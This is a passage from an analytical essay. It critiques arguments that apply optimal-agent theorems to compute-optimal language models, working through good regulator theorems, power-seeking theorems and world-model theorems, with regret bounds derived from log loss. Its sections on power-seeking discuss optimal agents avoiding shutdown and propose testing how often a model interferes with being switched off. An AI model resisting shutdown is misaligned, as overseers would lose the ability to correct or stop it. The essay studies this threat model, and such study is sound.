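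Gwern says explicitly that this conclusion depends on the loss. He compares the thesis with AIXI, a theoretical agent that solves every problem but needs impossible amounts of computation. He then lists ways real training might have fallen short, such as needing more text than exists or using an architecture that stopped improving at a poor level. He thinks GPT-3's results answered most of these doubts, but his evidence is that the loss kept falling as predicted, which doesn't show that little loss remains.

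Other writers argue that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because some text is much harder to predict than to write. Anyone with a computer can scramble a password with a standard one-way function and write down the scrambled version followed by the password, but predicting the password from the scrambled version means reversing the function. They conclude that the loss could still fall after the model had matched the ability of every human writer.

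Their critics accept that there is no such limit, but reply that the difficulty of a task is little evidence of the ability of the system that attempts it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that picks at random still wins a third of its games, even though it can't break the encryption. A model with limited resources reduces its loss where that is easiest, so it may never improve on the hardest predictions.

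A more sceptical argument is that even a perfect predictor of today's internet might not be a near-optimal agent. If someone prompts it with "The solution to this unsolved problem is", it should predict what usually follows those words online, which is seldom a solution. A cleverer prompt might not help if nothing on the internet resembles the text the user wants. Passive reading may also leave several explanations of the same text equally likely, where a scientist would run an experiment to choose between them. These sceptics concede that the evidence in human writing might imply more than any one writer knew, and they leave open how much.

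None of these arguments uses compute-optimal training as evidence that a model is close to the ideal predictor or applies a theorem about optimal agents to a language model.

### What each theorem assumes

The oldest of the theorems is about regulators, which are systems that keep something under control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of an airport control tower coping with snow and emergencies. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, meaning that the outcomes vary as little as possible.

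Conant and Ashby suppose that in some situation an optimal regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Making the more common outcome slightly more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each situation. If several actions lead to that outcome, the designer can keep one and drop the others. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

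This kind of optimality requires only that the outcome have the lowest possible entropy, regardless of prediction or payoff. A thermostat that holds a room at exactly −10 °C meets that standard as well as one that holds it at 20 °C. The conclusion is also weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that their theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, since an unnecessarily complicated one need not follow a fixed rule. A regulator that always takes the same action follows a fixed rule, so it can count as a model of the system even though it doesn't respond to the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen in mathematics.

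Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version with a much weaker assumption. An observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and its environment together, and the agent counts as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the two never leave that set. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on new input. The theorem doesn't assume optimality, so it doesn't matter how close a trained model is to the best one. But the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple artificial creatures do their tasks with no apparent model.

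#### Power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assume fully optimal agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it over many possible reward functions, with an adjustment for the reward of the state itself.

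A simple example illustrates one of their results. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or carry on and settle permanently in any of nine other states. If someone assigns rewards to the ten states at random, each is equally likely to have the highest. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown in nine cases out of ten, whatever the rewards represent.

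The proof depends on the agent choosing the best state. An agent with a small regret might settle for shutdown when its reward is almost as high as the best. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent can forfeit up to ε, shutdown is acceptable in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon^{10}}{10} + \varepsilon \;\approx\; 0.1 + \varepsilon$$

This is 20% of cases with a permitted regret of 0.1, and half of them with 0.4. In a few of those cases, shutdown is better than every other state by more than the permitted regret, so the agent has to accept it. In the rest, the agent might still avoid shutdown, but the optimality argument no longer guarantees that it will.

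Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, and that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, but note that designers don't choose reward functions at random, so a property of most reward functions may not hold for the ones people use.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about the danger from AI, and cites four papers that contain them, dated from 2015 to 2023. The papers make different assumptions, so each needs its own check. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), observes that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal for their reward. It covers a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, so a claim based on its results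 doesn't need the premise that large models are close to optimal.

#### World models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closest to what the argument needs, because they allow the agent to make mistakes. Their agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

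Anyone who can query such an agent can provably recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. For example, suppose an agent can press a lever 100 times, and a light comes on with some unknown probability after each press. Before starting, the agent has to commit to one of two goals: "the light comes on more than k times" or "it comes on at most k times". A competent agent chooses the first goal when k is small and the second when k is large. It switches when k is close to 100 times the probability that the light comes on.

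An agent with δ = 0.1 can choose the less likely goal only when the two are almost equally likely, at worst about 47% against 53%. With δ = 0.9 it can get the choice wrong at odds of up to ten to one. But as the number of presses grows, the odds become lopsided for almost every k, so even a careless agent reveals the probability. The error in the recovered probability P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

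For a transition with a probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 has a maximum error of 0.075. With δ = 0.9, the maximum rises to 0.22, and reducing it to 0.07 takes goals of depth 1,001. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the agent with δ = 0.1 has a maximum error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent doesn't have to learn rare events.

The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe and to less general agents, whose goals combine only two alternatives at a time.

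Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it has to reach with its very next action, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. This matters because the usual link between log loss and payoff covers only one-step decisions.

### How much regret can a small excess loss allow?

Suppose that a decision-maker uses a model's predictions to choose an action. The payoff depends on the action and on an outcome, and lies between 0 and 1. The decision-maker picks the action â with the highest expected payoff according to the model's probabilities q, while the best action under the true probabilities p is a*. If u is the payoff, then

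$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_p[u(a^*) - u(\hat a)] \;\le\; \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The first inequality holds because â is at least as good as a* under q, so any advantage of a* must come from the difference between p and q. The second is Pinsker's inequality. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the model's excess loss on that outcome in nats. One-step regret can therefore reach the square root of twice the excess loss.

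The square root makes a large difference when the excess loss is small:

| Excess loss at the decision | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|
| 0.157 nats (Chinchilla's estimated distance from the fitted floor) | 0.56 |
| 0.081 nats (the size term at 70 billion parameters) | 0.40 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.14 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.045 |
| 0.00005 nats | 0.01 |

Take a bet on an event whose true probability is 70%. The decision-maker wins one unit by guessing correctly whether it will happen. A model that gives the event 50% has an excess loss of

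$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

which is about the size term at 70 billion parameters. The best guess wins 0.7 units on average. A decision-maker who sees 50/50 and breaks the tie at random wins 0.5, so the regret is 0.2. One who always breaks ties the wrong way wins 0.3, for a regret of 0.4, almost exactly the highest possible.

A model that gives the same event 86% instead has an excess loss of about 0.085 nats, but the decision-maker makes the best guess every time and has no regret. Two models can therefore have nearly the same log loss and differ by 0.2 units in payoff.

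This also weakens any argument that starts from the bounded-optimal predictor. The bound works because p contains the true probabilities, so it requires the model to be close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Suppose that, for some budget, the bounded-optimal predictor gives the event 86%. The model that gives it 50% has a slightly lower loss on this event, so it could match the bounded-optimal predictor's overall loss by being slightly worse elsewhere. It would still make worse decisions about this event. So even closing the recipe gap completely would not limit how much more payoff the bounded-optimal predictor could bring.

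#### Averages can hide the decisions that matter

The table's figures apply to the excess loss at the moment of decision. Published losses are averages over all the tokens in a text, most of which involve no important decision. If one token in 1,000 is a decision like the bet, and the model predicts everything else perfectly, assigning 50/50 odds at the decisions adds only 0.00008 nats to its average loss, but the regret at each decision is still 0.2.

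Gwern's essay contains a similar calculation. He compares two versions of a sentence about a woman called Janelle, one of which calls her "he". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would need one extra bit for a sentence of about 70 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a dead character as alive come up even less often and barely affect the average. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss may be the most valuable, since a few rare decisions can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. If he is right, a model with a small excess loss may still lack much of what makes an agent competent.

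#### When the action changes the outcome

The bound also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the action, as when someone bets on the weather. In many decisions it does. Suppose doctors in the training text gave treatment A to 99% of patients and treatment B to 1%. A works 60% of the time and B works 90% of the time. The model is exactly right about A but gives B a 50% chance of working. Its excess loss is 0.37 nats on the patients who received B, but 0.0037 averaged over all patients. For that average, the formula gives a regret of at most 0.09. A decision-maker who trusts the model chooses A for everyone and has a regret of 0.3.

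The formula fails here because the average mostly reflects the treatment that doctors already preferred. Bounding the regret requires the excess loss for each action separately, including actions that people have rarely taken. Text is a poor source of data on those actions, and an agent that acts unlike the writers of its training text will often have to consider them.

Longer tasks are harder still, because excess losses add up when one payoff depends on a sequence of predicted tokens. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 with this bound requires a total excess loss of at most 0.005 nats, or 0.000005 per token, on the sequences that the agent's own actions produce. At 0.081 nats per token, the total is 81 nats and the bound is useless. Feder and Urbanke's best models on synthetic data finished about 0.0014 nats above the Bayes-optimal predictor, which limits one-step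 regret to about 0.05 but gives no useful limit over 1,000 steps.

These bounds describe worst cases, and most models do better. They are relevant because the argument depends on a guarantee, and a low average loss guarantees very little.

### Replies to these objections

Loss keeps falling with scale, so the excess may eventually become negligible, as defenders of the argument can reply, but the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that this would take an enormous amount of computation. By this rough estimate, training with ten times Chinchilla's computation lowers the highest possible one-step regret only from 0.56 to 0.46. Lowering it to 0.05 would require an excess of 0.00125 nats and about 600 billion times Chinchilla's computation.

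That estimate is pessimistic because recipes improve and real regret is usually below the maximum, but it is also optimistic because it treats the fitted floor as the entropy of text. The reply would be stronger with evidence that the loss falls quickly at the decisions that matter and in situations that an agent's own actions bring about. The fact that larger models make better decisions in practice is also good evidence, but it comes from measured performance and doesn't depend on compute-optimal training.

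Another reply is that some theorems tolerate imperfect agents. Richens and colleagues require only that the failure rate be bounded, and for long enough goals it can be high. They also trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It failed completely on some goals, which broke their assumption, so the theorem gave no useful bound. But when the agent's average regret was low, a simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell with the depth of the goals at about the rate in the theorem.

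This is the best of the replies, because it removes the need for near-optimality. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help explain how large models trained on many tasks acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. Applying it to a particular model still requires showing that the model's regret is low over long sequences of sub-goals in a named environment, which log loss on text doesn't measure. The experiment with average regret is encouraging, but its environment had only 20 states, far fewer than an office or a city.

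Another objection is that developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, which changes the objective from log loss to payoff. On the tasks used in training, a model that samples the losing move 40% of the time will learn to stop, so the problem in the puzzle above disappears.

Reinforcement learning does not remove the argument's other changes of meaning. It starts from one trained model and adjusts it by gradient descent, so it searches only a small part of the set of possible agents. Some of its algorithms provably reach the best policy, but the proofs usually assume unlimited experience, and real training runs are finite. The payoff is a score that developers chose, which might not be the one that a theorem uses or a user cares about. Developers can only reward what they or their software can judge, which leaves out many of the tasks on which people most want to know a model's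 regret. A defender of the argument would have to measure how far the model is from the best possible score on tasks like the ones in the conclusion.

### Starting from measured regret

A sound version of the argument begins with regret on a stated family of tasks, and doesn't mention compute-optimal training at all.

1. **Fix the tasks, the payoff and the running budget.** For example, take 1,000 office tasks that the developers held out of training, score each as a pass or a fail, and give every agent the same tools and the same number of operations per task.

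2. **Find limits for the regret.** Suppose that the model passes 80% of the tasks. Nobody can pass more than 100%, so its average regret is at most 0.20, even if nobody knows how good the best agent is. If another program passes 92% with the same budget, the regret is at least 0.12. The standard error of the 80% figure is about 1.3 percentage points.

3. **Check whether the theorem needs average or worst-case regret.** An agent can pass 99.5% of 1,000 tasks and still fail completely on five of them. Its average regret is at most 0.005, but its worst-case failure rate δ is 1 if the best agent could do those five, and Richens and colleagues' bound then allows any error. Establishing a worst-case figure takes many trials. An agent needs about 300 successes in a row on a single goal before one can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

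4. **Compare the environment with the theorem's.** This covers whether the agent can see the whole state, whether the probabilities stay fixed, and whether the tasks are long enough.

5. **State the conclusion for that family only, with its numbers.**

Suppose an agent works in a simulated warehouse with a finite number of fully visible states. Tests establish that, for every either-or goal of up to 101 steps, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, its choices can then be used to estimate the probability of any transition that happens 50% of the time to within 0.075. This holds for any model size and training method. The theorem doesn't extend to a real warehouse, where the agent can't see everything.

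The same approach works for the shutdown example. If an agent's regret is at most 0.02 for every assignment of rewards to the ten states, it avoids shutdown in at least 88% of assignments. But developers choose particular rewards, so this percentage is not the probability that a particular product will resist shutdown. To estimate that probability, it is better to test directly how often the model interferes when someone tries to switch it off, which doesn't require assuming that the model is close to optimal.
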